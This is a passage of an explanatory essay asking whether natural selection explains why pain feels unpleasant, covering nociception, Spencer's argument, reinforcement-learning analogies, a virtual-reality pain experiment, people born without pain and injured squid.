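# Can evolution explain why pain hurts? Conscious sensations as survival signals, and the limits of that account

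## What would it take to explain a feeling by evolution?

Pain is the unpleasant experience that usually comes with an injury or the threat of one. The common evolutionary explanation is that animals that hurt when something damaged them learned to avoid damage, and so lived longer and left more young than animals that did not. The parallel explanation for pleasure is that it draws animals towards food, warmth and mates. The idea dates from the nineteenth century, and biologists have since gathered a good deal of evidence that natural selection shaped the nerves and brain circuits behind pain. It is much less clear whether selection also explains the experience of pain, because, as far as anyone has shown, a nervous system might register damage and move the limb without any feeling.

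### A hand on a hot stove

When a hand touches a hot stove, nerve endings in the skin respond to the heat and send impulses up the arm to the spinal cord. Cells in the cord can then activate the muscles that pull the hand away, even without the brain's involvement. According to *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior*, heat, cold and pressure trigger withdrawal reflexes in anaesthetised animals as well as awake ones. In *The nociceptive withdrawal reflex does not adapt to joint position change*, Eckert, Riley and colleagues (2013) triggered a withdrawal reflex in ten people with brief electric shocks to the index finger.

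Popular accounts add that the hand is off the stove before the person feels pain. This is roughly right for a sudden burn, though the evidence comes from separate experiments that do not match perfectly. In *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses*, Thorell, Ydrefors and colleagues (2023) gave shocks to the sole of the foot and recorded from a muscle in the shin. They looked for responses between 50 and 150 milliseconds after the shock, and the muscle responded after about 96 milliseconds on average.

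Pain from heat takes longer. Plaghki, Decruynaere and colleagues (2010), in *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds*, warmed the back of the hand with a laser in nine volunteers, filmed the skin with an infrared camera, and asked them to take the hand away as soon as it hurt. The volunteers took about 305 milliseconds to respond to one kind of pain and 1,018 to another, counted from when the skin reached the temperature that triggers pain. The difference comes from the speed of the nerve fibres. Thin fibres with an insulating sheath, called Aδ fibres, conduct at about 13 metres per second and produce a quick, pricking "first pain". Bare C fibres conduct at about 0.8 metres per second and produce the burning "second pain" that follows. Over an arm 80 centimetres long, a signal takes some 60 milliseconds to reach the spinal cord at the faster speed and a full second at the slower one.

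Neither reaction time shows when the pain began, because each includes the time taken to decide and move. Brain recordings give a slightly closer estimate. *Somatotopic Representation of Second Pain in the Primary Somatosensory Cortex* reports an early brain response to a heat pulse on the hand that peaks at about 160 milliseconds. So the reflex command probably leaves the spinal cord before the person feels anything, and almost certainly well before the burning starts. But it may precede first pain by no more than a tenth of a second, and the comparison is between a reflex to a shock on the foot and a brain response to heat on the hand.

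The stove also has to be properly hot. When Plaghki and colleagues warmed the skin slowly, the C fibres triggered pain at about 42 °C, roughly three degrees below the threshold for fast pain. If a hotplate heats up gradually, a person touching it may well feel pain first and then deliberately take their hand away.

Still, in the sudden case the reflex has already pulled the hand away, so the pain that follows must have some other function, or none. Williams (2023), in *Pain*, lists several things that pain-related behaviour achieves after the reflex: the animal locates the injury and judges its severity, remembers the circumstances, guards the wound while it heals, saves energy, and avoids similar places afterwards. Some of these depend on learning from reward and punishment, which raises separate questions. And the usefulness of these behaviours does not show that the feeling causes them,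 since the nerve signals that accompany the feeling might be enough to produce the behaviour.

### Detecting damage and minding it

In the stove case, everyday speech uses the word "pain" for two things. Nociception is the detection of actual or threatened tissue damage by nerves. Pain is the unpleasant conscious experience that usually, but not always, goes with it. Nociception can raise blood pressure or make a limb jerk away. *Nociception versus Pain*, a page from the University of California, San Francisco, points out that neither response implies that anyone feels pain. The foot experiment provides a modest example, since 63 of the 445 reflexes that Thorell and colleagues recorded came with ratings below the point on the scale where pain begins.

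Pain can occur without any damage that a doctor can find, so the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), the main professional body in the field, worded its current definition loosely. In *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) define pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does. The notes to the definition add that nobody can infer pain from activity in sensory neurons alone. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, object that the definition ties pain to tissue damage but also allows pain without it. That is a problem for clinicians who have to decide what a patient's pain indicates, but it matters less here, where the definition only has to distinguish the experience of pain from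 the detection of damage.

The IASP's definition of pain leaves open whether pain evolved for a purpose. In 2011 Wright proposed a rival definition, under which pain is an unpleasant sensation that has evolved to motivate behaviour that limits tissue damage or promotes recovery. This would make it true by definition that pain evolved for a purpose, because a sensation that had not would not count as pain.

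The words "sensory and emotional" also mark a division within the experience itself. The pain of a burnt palm has a location, a strength and a quality, such as sharp or burning. It is also unpleasant. The pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience is called its valence. Under the IASP's earlier notes, from 1979, a pricking sensation that resembles pain but is not unpleasant "should not be called pain". An evolutionary account therefore has to explain both the information about where and how badly the hand is burnt and the fact that the person minds.

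### What selection can explain

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, the differences pass from parents to offspring, and some variants lead to more offspring than others. Those variants then become more common. Among peoples who kept cattle, for instance, adults who could still digest milk left more descendants, and the gene variants behind that ability spread. Sensitivity to pain meets at least the first two conditions. People differ in it, and Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, attribute about 40 per cent of that variation to genetic differences.

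Evolutionary success means fitness, the expected contribution of offspring to later generations. Survival matters only as far as it contributes to fitness. Ageing is the standard example, because a gene that wears the body out late in life can spread if it helps the body reproduce early on.

An adaptation is a trait that spread because it raised the fitness of those who had it. Blood clotting is one, since it stops an animal from bleeding to death through a small cut. The redness of blood is a by-product, or "spandrel", because haemoglobin spread for its ability to carry oxygen and happens to be red. By-products can be harmful. Nesse and Schulkin give the example of epilepsy, where each seizure makes further seizures more likely, with no benefit to anyone. An exaptation is an old trait put to a new use. For example, two of the tiny bones that carry sound through the human middle ear descend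 from bones that formed the jaw joint in our distant ancestors.

A feeling could in principle belong under any of these headings. The hurt of a burn might have spread because it helped animals survive or reproduce. It might instead be a by-product of a useful nervous system, as the redness of blood is a by-product of haemoglobin. Or one feeling might have evolved from another. Nesse and Schulkin suggest that guilt, anxiety and low mood may have developed from physical pain, though they call the evidence preliminary.

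All of this explains why a trait spread, which is a separate question from how it works. The ethologist Nico Tinbergen divided the explanation of any trait into four parts: how its mechanism operates, how it develops as the animal grows, what advantage it brought, and what earlier forms it descends from. A hand's withdrawal from a hot stove can be explained by Aδ fibres and the spinal cord, or by ancestors who burnt themselves less and raised more children. Both explanations can be true, and neither replaces the other. In Williams's view, pain research has concentrated on mechanisms and given little attention to evolution beyond accepting that acute pain protects the body.

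The two questions are harder to keep apart for feelings. A biologist can work out why blood clotting spread because what clotting does is obvious. Explaining why a feeling spread requires knowing what the feeling does beyond what the accompanying nerve signals do, and that is part of what remains unsolved about how pain works.

### Spencer's proposal

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer gave the evolutionary explanation its classic form in *The Principles of Psychology* and repeated it in 1879 in *The Data of Ethics*. He began by observing that intense cold and intense heat cause acute suffering and kill if they last, while moderate warmth is pleasant and good for the body. Eating gives most pleasure when the body most needs food. The most bitter plants are poisonous in very small amounts. He concluded that pains go with actions that injure the organism, and pleasures with actions that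 benefit it.

He then argued that things could hardly have turned out otherwise. He took "pleasure" to mean a feeling that a creature tries to bring into consciousness and keep there, and "pain" to mean a feeling that it tries to get rid of. A species whose animals tried to keep the feelings that went with injurious actions, and to get rid of those that went with beneficial ones, would soon die out through "persistence in the injurious and avoidance of the beneficial". So the only species that can have survived are those in which, "on the average", agreeable feelings went with life-preserving activities and disagreeable feelings with destructive ones. Within a species, the animals with better-adjusted feelings would live longer, leave more young and gradually replace the rest. He added that creatures too simple to foresee distant consequences could have no other guide.

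Spencer knew the objection that animals sometimes eat poisonous plants and people drink themselves to ruin. He replied that selection can fit feelings only to the surroundings in which a species evolved. A species that spreads into new country meets plants and enemies that its likes and dislikes have not prepared it for, and it suffers until the worst-adjusted individuals have died off. Human beings had changed their own surroundings by settling in large societies, and he thought that people with feelings suited to hunting and raiding now had to do indoor work and monotonous labour. He doubted that natural selection alone could correct the mismatch in so complex a creature. He relied mostly on the inheritance of changes acquired through use and habit, a mechanism that biologists have since abandoned.

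He also saw that the feelings need not benefit the individual. In many insects, the male lives only until he has mated, and the female dies once she has laid her eggs. Selection requires that the feelings benefit "the race". A modern biologist would speak of fitness instead, and would be wary of the idea that selection acts for the good of a species, but the observation about insects is still correct.

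The argument's weakness is that it starts by replacing "pain" with "a feeling that a creature tries to get rid of". It then explains why creatures try to get rid of the states that go with harm, but not why those states hurt. Spencer seems to have been aware of this. At the end of the same chapter he asked what pleasures and pains are in themselves, and wrote that the question "appears unanswerable". He instead offered a few observations, including that a burn causes both a pain with a definite location and a distress with none. This is close to the modern distinction between the sensory side of pain and its valence.

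### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of Spencer's idea often merge three claims. The machinery claim is that selection built the nerves, spinal pathways and brain circuits that produce pain. The feeling claim is that selection explains why activity in those circuits hurts, rather than feeling pleasant, neutral or like nothing. The tuning claim is that each feeling is well matched to the needs of survival.

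The machinery claim is the easiest to test, because biologists can study pain machinery as they would the heart or the eye. They can look for inherited variation, compare species, and see what happens to animals whose nociception fails. Nesse and Schulkin call it "obvious and extensively documented" that the pain system is a useful adaptation.

That evidence, however strong, does not support the claim about feeling. An animal without working pain nerves loses both the signals and the experience, so we can't tell from its later injuries which of the two it needed. Explaining the feeling by selection in the ordinary way requires showing that ancestral animals differed in how harm felt to them, that they passed on this difference, and that the difference in feeling changed what they did. The last condition is the main difficulty. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890, not Spencer's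 book of the same title), credited Spencer and others with the explanation but argued that it works only if pleasures and pains have effects. Someone who holds that the feeling and the brain process are the same thing will say that the condition is met automatically, but that view is a philosophical position that no amount of evidence about nerves and injuries can establish.

The tuning claim does not follow from the machinery claim either. Selection favours a mechanism if its benefits outweigh its harms over whole lifetimes and across many individuals, even if it often misfires. The usefulness of pain in a burnt hand therefore does not show that a toothache has the right strength, or that a back should go on aching for years after it has healed. Spencer's phrase "on the average" allows for such cases, although he also expected selection to tend towards perfect adjustment. Survival is also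 not quite the right test, because a feeling that drove an animal to mate and die, as Spencer's insects do, could be perfectly tuned to fitness.

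## How could pain and pleasure steer an animal towards survival?

The withdrawal reflex pulls a hand off a hot stove, but it doesn't prevent the next burn. An animal has to learn to avoid that, and most accounts of what pain and pleasure are for treat them as reinforcement signals, which make the behaviour before them more or less likely in future.

### Feedback that comes too late

Suppose an animal had no pain or pleasure signals and could learn only from whether it survived and bred. If it died of an infected burn, it could learn nothing from the injury. If it raised young, it could learn from that success, but this would happen only a few times in its life, and after many thousands of acts, most of which made no difference. Working out which acts contributed to an outcome is known as the credit assignment problem.

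Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares this to running a firm whose only feedback is whether it has gone bankrupt. The managers make millions of decisions about staff, shops and advertising, but if the firm fails, they cannot tell whether to blame the accountant, the location of the head office or a war. Across a very large number of firms, good decisions would still turn up more often among the survivors. Natural selection works in much the same way, which is why it takes so many deaths and generations.

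Even feedback after every attempt can be too coarse. Branwen describes a program by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy that learned to play the video game Pong by treating every move in a won game as good and every move in a lost game as bad. The method often penalised a good return because the program missed the ball later. The program took roughly 200,000 games to become slightly better than the built-in opponent.

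Selection works over generations, but it can produce a nervous system that reacts to events as good or bad within seconds, soon enough to help an animal during its own life. A reward function is a rule that assigns a positive or negative value to each outcome a learner meets. In an animal, it might give burnt skin a negative value and sugar on the tongue a positive one. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out that engineers choose the rewards for an artificial learner, while biologists attribute an animal's rewards to selection over earlier generations.

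*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also describes evolution as adjusting the reward function slowly while learning adjusts behaviour quickly. A programmer can define a reward that always tracks the survival of a simulated creature's genes, but only because the programmer stands outside the simulation. A real animal's reward function can use only what the animal's senses detect, so it relies on proxies such as sweetness, which are easy to sense and indicated fitness in ancestral conditions. The most useful reward function may not match fitness exactly.

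### Learning from a burn

A very simple learning rule shows what such a signal can do:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the value the learner expects from an action, such as touching the stove. The outcome, r, is the value the reward function assigns to what happened. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience shifts the expectation. The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old V. The difference r − V is the prediction error, or how much better or worse the outcome was than expected.

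Suppose a burn counts as −10, the learning rate is 0.3, and the animal at first expects nothing from the stove, so V is 0.

| Touch | Expected value before | Outcome | Prediction error | Expected value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −10 | −10 | −3 |
| Second | −3 | −10 | −7 | −5.1 |
| Third | −5.1 | −10 | −4.9 | −6.57 |

Each burn is equally bad, but the animal learns less each time because it increasingly expects the burn. After n touches the expected value is −10(1 − 0.7ⁿ), which approaches −10. If the stove is cold on the fourth touch, the outcome is 0 and the prediction error is +6.57, so the expected value rises to about −4.6.

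In real life, one bad burn is usually enough to make an animal avoid a stove, which corresponds to a learning rate near 1. But an animal that learns this fast can learn a false lesson from one freak accident. The lesson may also last, because an animal that never touches the stove again never finds out that it is cold. The numbers here are only an illustration, but the idea has a long history in psychology. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a closely related rule to describe how animals learn that one event predicts another.

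There is some evidence that brains compute quantities of this kind. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2025) writes in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, represents the expected value of things an animal sees. Some of its cells respond when an expected reward fails to arrive. Cells that release dopamine send a further error signal to the striatum, deep in the brain, where it helps form habits. Much of this work concerns food and other rewards, so it supports the general scheme better than it supports any particular account of pain. The rule also works the same way whether or not the animal feels the −10.

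### One part acts and another scores

An animal needs some way to turn expected values into actions. In a common design for learning systems, called actor-critic, one part (the actor) chooses what to do and another (the critic) estimates how good the current situation is. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action if things turn out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if they turn out worse.

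This helps when harm comes some time after the action that caused it. Once the critic has learned that a glowing hotplate tends to come before a burn, its score drops when the hand starts to move towards the plate instead of when the burn happens, and the actor can learn from that drop without another injury. Psychologists call the burn a primary reinforcer, because its value is unlearned, and the glow a secondary reinforcer, because it gets its value from what follows it.

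Rolls describes a broadly similar arrangement in primates. The orbitofrontal cortex learns which sights and sounds go with rewards and punishments, and the anterior cingulate cortex learns which actions obtain the reward or avoid the punishment. For example, a person first learns that a certain fruit tastes good, and then how to get it off the tree.

### Goals instead of movements

Genes could in principle steer an animal without pain or pleasure by specifying the right movement for every occasion. They do this for the withdrawal reflex, where the same response is nearly always right. Rolls (2014), in *Emotion and decision-making explained*, argues that for most behaviour it is better for genes to specify the goals and let the animal learn how to reach them.

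His first reason is flexibility. If genes make sweetness rewarding, people can learn any action that leads to something sweet, whether climbing a tree, setting a trap or paying in a shop, even if no ancestor ever performed it. His second reason is that it takes less genetic information to specify that tissue damage is bad than to list every way of avoiding it, and there is less to go wrong. This is an argument from principle, not a measurement, but it is hard to see how a list of movements could cover the variety of what mammals do.

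In his 2025 paper, Rolls estimates that there may be about a hundred primary reinforcers, each dependent on different genes. Their strengths have to be in proportion, since an animal that valued sugar far above safety would soon be killed by a predator. He also notes that a food becomes less pleasant as an animal eats it, while other foods remain attractive. This pushes the animal towards a varied diet even though it knows nothing about nutrition.

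Experimenters can test whether an animal is acting for a goal. They train it to work for a food, let it eat that food until it is full, and then give it the chance to work again. After a little training, the animal stops working because the food has lost its value. After long practice, it often keeps working because the action has become a habit. So rewards and punishments guide behaviour most directly while an animal is still learning or when circumstances change. Rolls thinks emotions are also strongest then. But he defines an emotion as a state that a reward or punishment produces, and allows that such states might guide action without being conscious.

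The learning rule also simplifies by reducing every outcome to a single number. Hamidi and Deacon review doubts about whether this works for all of an animal's goals, since some choices may not be comparable on one scale. They also discuss a rival tradition in which animals act to keep quantities such as temperature, water and energy near the levels the body needs. On that view, a drink is good because it corrects a shortage, and it loses its value once the shortage is gone. The two approaches may be compatible. In Rolls's account, different rewards are valued on a common scale so that they can compete, but each value stays tied to a particular reward, so a thirsty animal looks for water rather than something else of equal value.

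### A slow check on fast learning

Fast learning helps an animal survive only if its reward function favours survival. An animal that found burns pleasant would quickly learn to burn itself. Branwen therefore describes evolution and learning as two levels of one process. Learning, the inner level, is fast and makes good use of experience, but it can pursue the wrong thing. Selection, the outer level, is slow and wasteful, but it depends on whether animals leave offspring, so lineages with badly misguided learning die out and those with better reward functions replace them.

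One of Branwen's examples is a 2018 experiment by the company DeepMind with programs that played capture the flag in teams. During each match, the programs learned from points for events such as taking a flag. Frequent points made learning quick, but a program could collect many and still lose. The researchers therefore added a second level, in which they kept a population of 30 programs and replaced those that won fewer matches with altered copies of those that won more. Some alterations changed how many points each event was worth, so the population gradually came to use scoring rules that helped it win.

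This is much the same as Spencer's argument, with a learning mechanism added. In this version, likes and dislikes affect survival because they train the animal. Evolution, the outer level, corrects only faults that reduce reproduction, and only over generations, so an individual's reward function can be badly wrong for decades. Branwen also suggests, more speculatively, that pain is unpleasant because it must act as a check on a person's own plans, and it couldn't do that if the person could switch it off.

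### Evolving learners in a simulated world

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman built a simulation in which both levels operated. Their creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, walls to bump into and trees to shelter in. Each creature had two small neural networks. The action network turned what the creature sensed into a movement, and the evaluation network turned the same input into a single score for how good the situation was.

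The creatures inherited both networks, with mutations. The evaluation network then stayed fixed for life, unlike the critic in an ordinary actor-critic system, which learns its estimates. The action network learned from the evaluation network's scores. If a move raised the score, the creature became more likely to make that move again in similar conditions, and if the score fell, less likely. The creatures received no outside signal that plants were good or carnivores bad. A creature born with an evaluation network that gave high scores to being near carnivores would learn to approach them, and would probably not live to reproduce.

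Ackley and Littman compared populations that both learned and evolved with others that only learned, only evolved, kept fixed random networks or moved at random. Those that did both lasted longest. But *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) reports that the original paper gave no measures of variation or statistical tests, and too few details for anyone to repeat the experiment exactly.

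They rebuilt the simulation and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, stopping any run that reached 2,000 time steps. They also tried creatures that used short lists of adjustable rules instead of neural networks. The table gives the average number of steps before a population died out.

| | Neural networks | Lists of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
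| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

Creatures that moved at random lasted 864 steps on average, and those with fixed random networks lasted 905.

Combining evolution with learning worked best for both kinds of creature, as Ackley and Littman had found. With neural networks, though, the combination did only about 6 per cent better than learning alone, and evolution without learning did worse than moving at random. Because selection could not improve the evaluation network in the learning-only populations, this small difference suggests that the neural version benefited much more from being able to learn than from having evolved goals to learn from. The limit of 2,000 steps may have hidden part of evolution's contribution, since selection needs time to work and more of the combined populations than of the others were still alive when their runs stopped. The simulation shows that inherited scores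 can guide learning and help a population to last, but not that animal brains evolved this way.

### When the lesson is over

The teaching account explains phasic pain, the brief pain at the moment of harm, better than tonic pain, the lasting pain afterwards. A burn may throb for a week more or less whatever the person does. If every action brings the same −10, the learning rule lowers the value of all of them equally, so the person has no reason to prefer one. People can still learn from lasting pain when it varies with what they do, as when a sprained ankle hurts more under weight, but a steady ache provides very little information about how to act.

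The neuroscientist Patrick Wall, in 1979, and the psychologists Robert Bolles and Michael Fanselow, in 1980, proposed that lasting pain has a different function, which is to encourage rest while the body heals, so that the animal saves energy and does not reopen the wound.

Tong, Denison and colleagues (2025), in *Phasic and tonic pain serve distinct functions during adaptive behaviour*, tested whether the two kinds of pain affect behaviour differently. Participants wearing virtual-reality headsets walked around a real space four metres square, which they saw as a forest full of pineapples. They picked the fruit by reaching for it and dropped it into baskets to earn points towards a bonus of up to £10. Yellow pineapples were harmless, but green ones gave a brief electric shock, rather like a thorn, to the middle finger of the picking hand.

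The first experiment, with 24 people in the analysis, varied the strength of the shock. The more a shock hurt, the fewer green pineapples people picked, and the further they were willing to go for a yellow one. The second experiment, with 31 people, added tonic pain from an inflatable cuff around the other upper arm. Participants wore the cuff throughout, but the researchers inflated it to a painful pressure for only half of the one-minute rounds.

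The cuff made no detectable difference to which fruit people chose. With or without it, green pineapples made up a little under half of the harvest when the green ones gave no shock, and roughly a quarter when people rated the shock at 7 out of 10. The cuff did seem to slow people slightly. Average hand speed fell by about 2 per cent, and the harvest fell from 18.2 pineapples a minute to 17.9. Both differences were statistically significant in a test that looked only for the slowing the researchers had predicted. In a test for a change in either direction, the difference in the harvest would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

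To describe these effects, Tong and colleagues fitted a model in which each pineapple's value is its reward minus the pain of picking it and the effort of getting there. The best speed is a trade-off, because moving fast takes effort but moving slowly means missing other fruit. In a simplified form, a move that takes time T has an effort penalty of k/T and loses R × T in missed rewards, where R is the average reward available per unit of time. The total loss is lowest when T = √(k/R), so anything that raises k, the penalty for hurrying, makes it best to slow down.

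In the fitted model, phasic pain lowered the value of the green fruit, and tonic pain raised the penalty for moving quickly. The constant that scales this penalty was about 40 per cent higher with the cuff inflated, but people's hands moved only 2 per cent more slowly, so the constant does not directly measure how much they slowed. It is still useful for stating Wall's idea precisely: lasting pain need not make any one action look worse than another, as long as it raises the penalty for vigorous action in general.

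The experiment provides less evidence about learning. Tong and colleagues describe phasic pain as a teaching signal, but participants learned in practice rounds which colour gave shocks, the analysis excluded those rounds, and the fitted model does not include learning. The experiment therefore measured how people weighed a pain they already expected. Green was the painful colour for everyone, so some people may have avoided green pineapples partly because they looked unripe, although that would not explain why stronger shocks made people avoid them more.

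In the first experiment the researchers also measured sweating, through changes in how well the skin conducts electricity. The response to seeing a green pineapple correlated with how strongly people avoided that fruit, but not clearly with how painful they said the shock was. The response to the shock showed the opposite pattern. This hints that the value a brain uses to make choices can differ from the pain a person reports. The evidence is weak, because the experiment had only 24 people and the contrast is between results that reached statistical significance and results that did not.

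The tight cuff may instead have slowed participants by distracting them. The experiment did not include an equally distracting but painless cuff or noise. Tong and colleagues reply that pain may work partly by demanding attention, which is reasonable but leaves open whether the slowing is specific to pain. The participants also had no injury to recover from. Studies of injured animals would be needed to test whether those that slow down after a real wound heal better or live longer.

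## What shows that natural selection has shaped pain?

If selection favored the pain system because it protects the body, individuals without it should fare worse. Researchers have looked for this effect in people born unable to feel pain and in injured squid. Species that face unusual dangers might also have unusual pain systems, and researchers have looked for these in African mole-rats and a mouse that eats scorpions.

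### People born without pain

The best-known genetic study of the inability to feel pain began with a ten-year-old boy who performed on the street, putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died before he turned fourteen, after jumping off a roof. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes six children aged 4 to 14, from three families in northern Pakistan, who had never felt pain in any part of the body.

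The children could feel touch, tickling and pressure, and could tell warm from cold. When a doctor squeezed the Achilles tendon, pressed a thumbnail into a fingertip or took blood, they felt it but did not describe it as painful or unpleasant. All six had injured their lips or tongue by biting them in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had also had fractures or bone infections, which were discovered only because a child limped or stopped using a limb.

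Cox and colleagues traced the condition to the gene SCN9A, which carries the instructions for the main part of a channel called Nav1.7. The channel sits in the outer membrane of nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect damage. When it opens, sodium flows into the cell and helps to start a nerve impulse. Each of the three families had a different mutation, but all the mutations put an early stop signal in the gene, so the cell makes a shortened protein or none.

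To check that the shortened proteins did not work, the researchers put normal and mutated versions of the gene into human kidney cells and measured the sodium current. The current averaged 373 picoamperes per picofarad (a unit that adjusts for cell size) with the normal gene and 5 or 6 with the mutated versions, which was no different from the background current. The children therefore most likely feel no pain because their nociceptors cannot fire properly. Cox and colleagues could not rule out a fault in the spinal cord or brain, which also contain a little Nav1.7.

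The three families belonged to the same clan, but *Loss-of-function mutations in the Nav1.7 gene underlie congenital indifference to pain* (2007) reports mutations in the same gene in nine families of seven nationalities. Other variants of the gene, SCN9A, instead cause attacks of burning pain.

The injuries are also similar across cases. A British girl described in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress. At four she broke a bone in her foot, and because she was not in pain, doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection and delayed the X-ray by weeks. By age five she had learned from adults not to bite her fingers. People can evidently learn from instruction some of what they would otherwise learn from pain, at least when someone is there to teach them.

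Joint damage is harder to prevent in this way. According to GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, most affected people eventually develop badly damaged joints, usually in the ankles, hips and lower back. Nesse and Schulkin attribute some of this damage to a lack of small movements. Most people relieve pressure on their skin and cartilage by shifting their weight many times an hour, before they feel any real pain.

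People who lose pain later in life suffer similar injuries. Syphilis can destroy pain pathways, and the patient's joints then wear away. Some people with leprosy lose so much feeling in their fingers that a cigarette can burn the flesh down to the bone. These patients grew up with pain and know that cigarettes burn, so their injuries can't be due to never having learned what is harmful. But leprosy also removes touch, so it is a less exact test than the loss of SCN9A.

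### Do they die younger?

Injuries affect natural selection only if they reduce the number of offspring. Nesse and Schulkin list early death among the results of being born without pain, and MedlinePlus' *Congenital insensitivity to pain* reports that repeated injuries often shorten life. The Conversation's *why don't some people feel pain?* attributes a lack of affected males over 20 to serious accidents. Yet Cox and colleagues report no increase in early deaths in their three families. This is weak evidence that the condition is safe, because the oldest of the six children was 14, and the boy who jumped from the roof was not one of them. He probably had the same condition, since his mother carried one of the mutations, but the researchers had no DNA from him.

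None of these sources gives a death rate by age. Calculating one would require knowing how many people are born with the condition, and estimates differ widely. GeneReviews gives a figure of about one in a million, based on fewer than 30 known cases in the United Kingdom, while *A Systematic Review of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain, a Rare Disease* cites an estimate of one in 25,000.

The known cases are also not a random sample. Doctors usually discover the condition because a child keeps getting hurt, so they may never see people with milder injuries, which makes the condition look more dangerous than it is. They also miss children who die before they are diagnosed, which makes it look safer, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

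Some of the deaths have nothing to do with pain. Mutations in another gene, NTRK1, remove both pain and the ability to sweat, and the resulting fevers can be fatal. These mutations also often cause intellectual disability. People without a working SCN9A gene provide a better test of what losing pain does, because they sweat normally and usually have normal intelligence, although they cannot smell. Mice bred without any Nav1.7 die soon after birth, apparently because they do not feed. This suggests that the channel does something essential in mice besides its work in nociceptors, so mice are a less useful test.

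People can grow up and have children without pain. *Case Report: Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* describes a woman of 37 who had damaged her corneas and tongue, burnt herself and broken bones in childhood, but had no other notable medical history and had given birth. However, she lived in a society with doctors and X-rays. An ancestral child with an unnoticed bone infection would presumably have been much less likely to survive and have children, but no one has been able to measure the difference. The human cases provide very good evidence that working nociceptors prevent injury, moderate evidence that they prolong life, and almost no direct evidence about how they affect the number of children people have.

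### Injured squid and hungry fish

Experimenters can assign injuries to animals at random and count the survivors, which they cannot do with people. The clearest example concerns sensitisation, in which an animal that has been injured reacts more strongly to a harmful stimulus, or reacts to a touch it would normally ignore. In people, sensitisation often comes with soreness that outlasts the injury.

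*Nociceptive Sensitization Reduces Predation Risk* (Crook, Dickson and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with longfin squid and black sea bass, which hunt them in the wild. The researchers cut the tip off one arm of some squid, a minor injury for the animal. In some of these squid, they first injected the arm with magnesium chloride, which blocked all nerve activity there during the cut and so prevented sensitisation. Two other groups had no injury, and only one of them received the injection. Six hours later, the squid spent 30 minutes in a large tank with the fish.

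The following numbers combine the death rates in *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* (Walters, 2018) with the group sizes in *Pain's Benefit to Squid May Hold Clues to Chronic Human Pain* (Lee, 2014).

| Group | Squid | Killed in 30 minutes | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninjured | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Uninjured, anaesthetic | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| Injured | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Injured, anaesthetic | 16 | 13 | 81% |

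The fish turned towards injured squid and chased them from further away, whether or not the squid had received the anaesthetic, although human observers could see no difference in how injured and uninjured squid looked or swam. The injured squid without anaesthetic partly made up for this added danger by starting their defences earlier. Oceanbites' *Making the best of a bad situation* describes the regular sequence of these defences, in which the squid first relies on camouflage, then flashes patterns on its skin or swims slowly away, then jets off, and finally releases ink. Squid injured under anaesthetic did not start their defences any earlier than uninjured ones, and more of them died.

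The injured squid that were anaesthetised seem to have regained sensation before they met the fish but lacked the heightened alertness that their injury would otherwise have caused. Walters, who took part in the experiment, writes that the drug's direct effects wore off long before the encounter. The drug also made no clear difference to uninjured squid. Lee's news report, however, states that the anaesthetic kept the squid from registering their injury for about six hours, which would mean that they were still numb when they met the fish and perhaps less able to react.

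The numbers are small. In the two injured groups, 13 of 16 squid died in one and 11 of 20 in the other. If sensitisation made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still arise by chance in roughly one such experiment in six (Fisher's exact test). The deaths alone are therefore only suggestive, but the case is stronger because the anaesthetic also removed the early defences, which are how sensitisation should help a squid survive, if it does.

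These injured squid moved about as much as uninjured ones, which doesn't support Wall's proposal that lasting pain makes an injured animal rest. Their injury made them watchful instead. In earlier work, crushing one fin made the nociceptors in both fins more sensitive and caused them to fire on their own. A squid can learn very little from such widespread activity about where the wound is. Walters suggests that the location may matter less to a squid than registering that it has been hurt and that the place is dangerous.

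Some other animals show a similar benefit. Electric shocks made small freshwater crustaceans called amphipods spend more time in shelter, and goldfish then caught fewer of them. Fruit fly larvae roll like a corkscrew when a parasitic wasp pierces their skin, which helps them escape. They stop rolling if researchers silence their nociceptors. The evidence from mammals is less direct. *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens* describes mice with long-lasting nerve pain that avoided the smell of predator urine more strongly than other mice, but researchers did not test whether this helped them survive an actual predator.

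### Rodents that lost one kind of pain

A trait that selection maintains because it is useful may disappear where it becomes a burden. In East Africa, naked mole-rats live in crowded burrows where the carbon dioxide they breathe out builds up. Carbon dioxide makes body fluids more acidic, and acid hurts most mammals. In 2008 Thomas Park and colleagues injected the paws of naked mole-rats with dilute acid and, in other tests, with capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot. Neither produced the usual signs of pain. The animals still reacted to formalin, another irritant, so they had not lost pain altogether.

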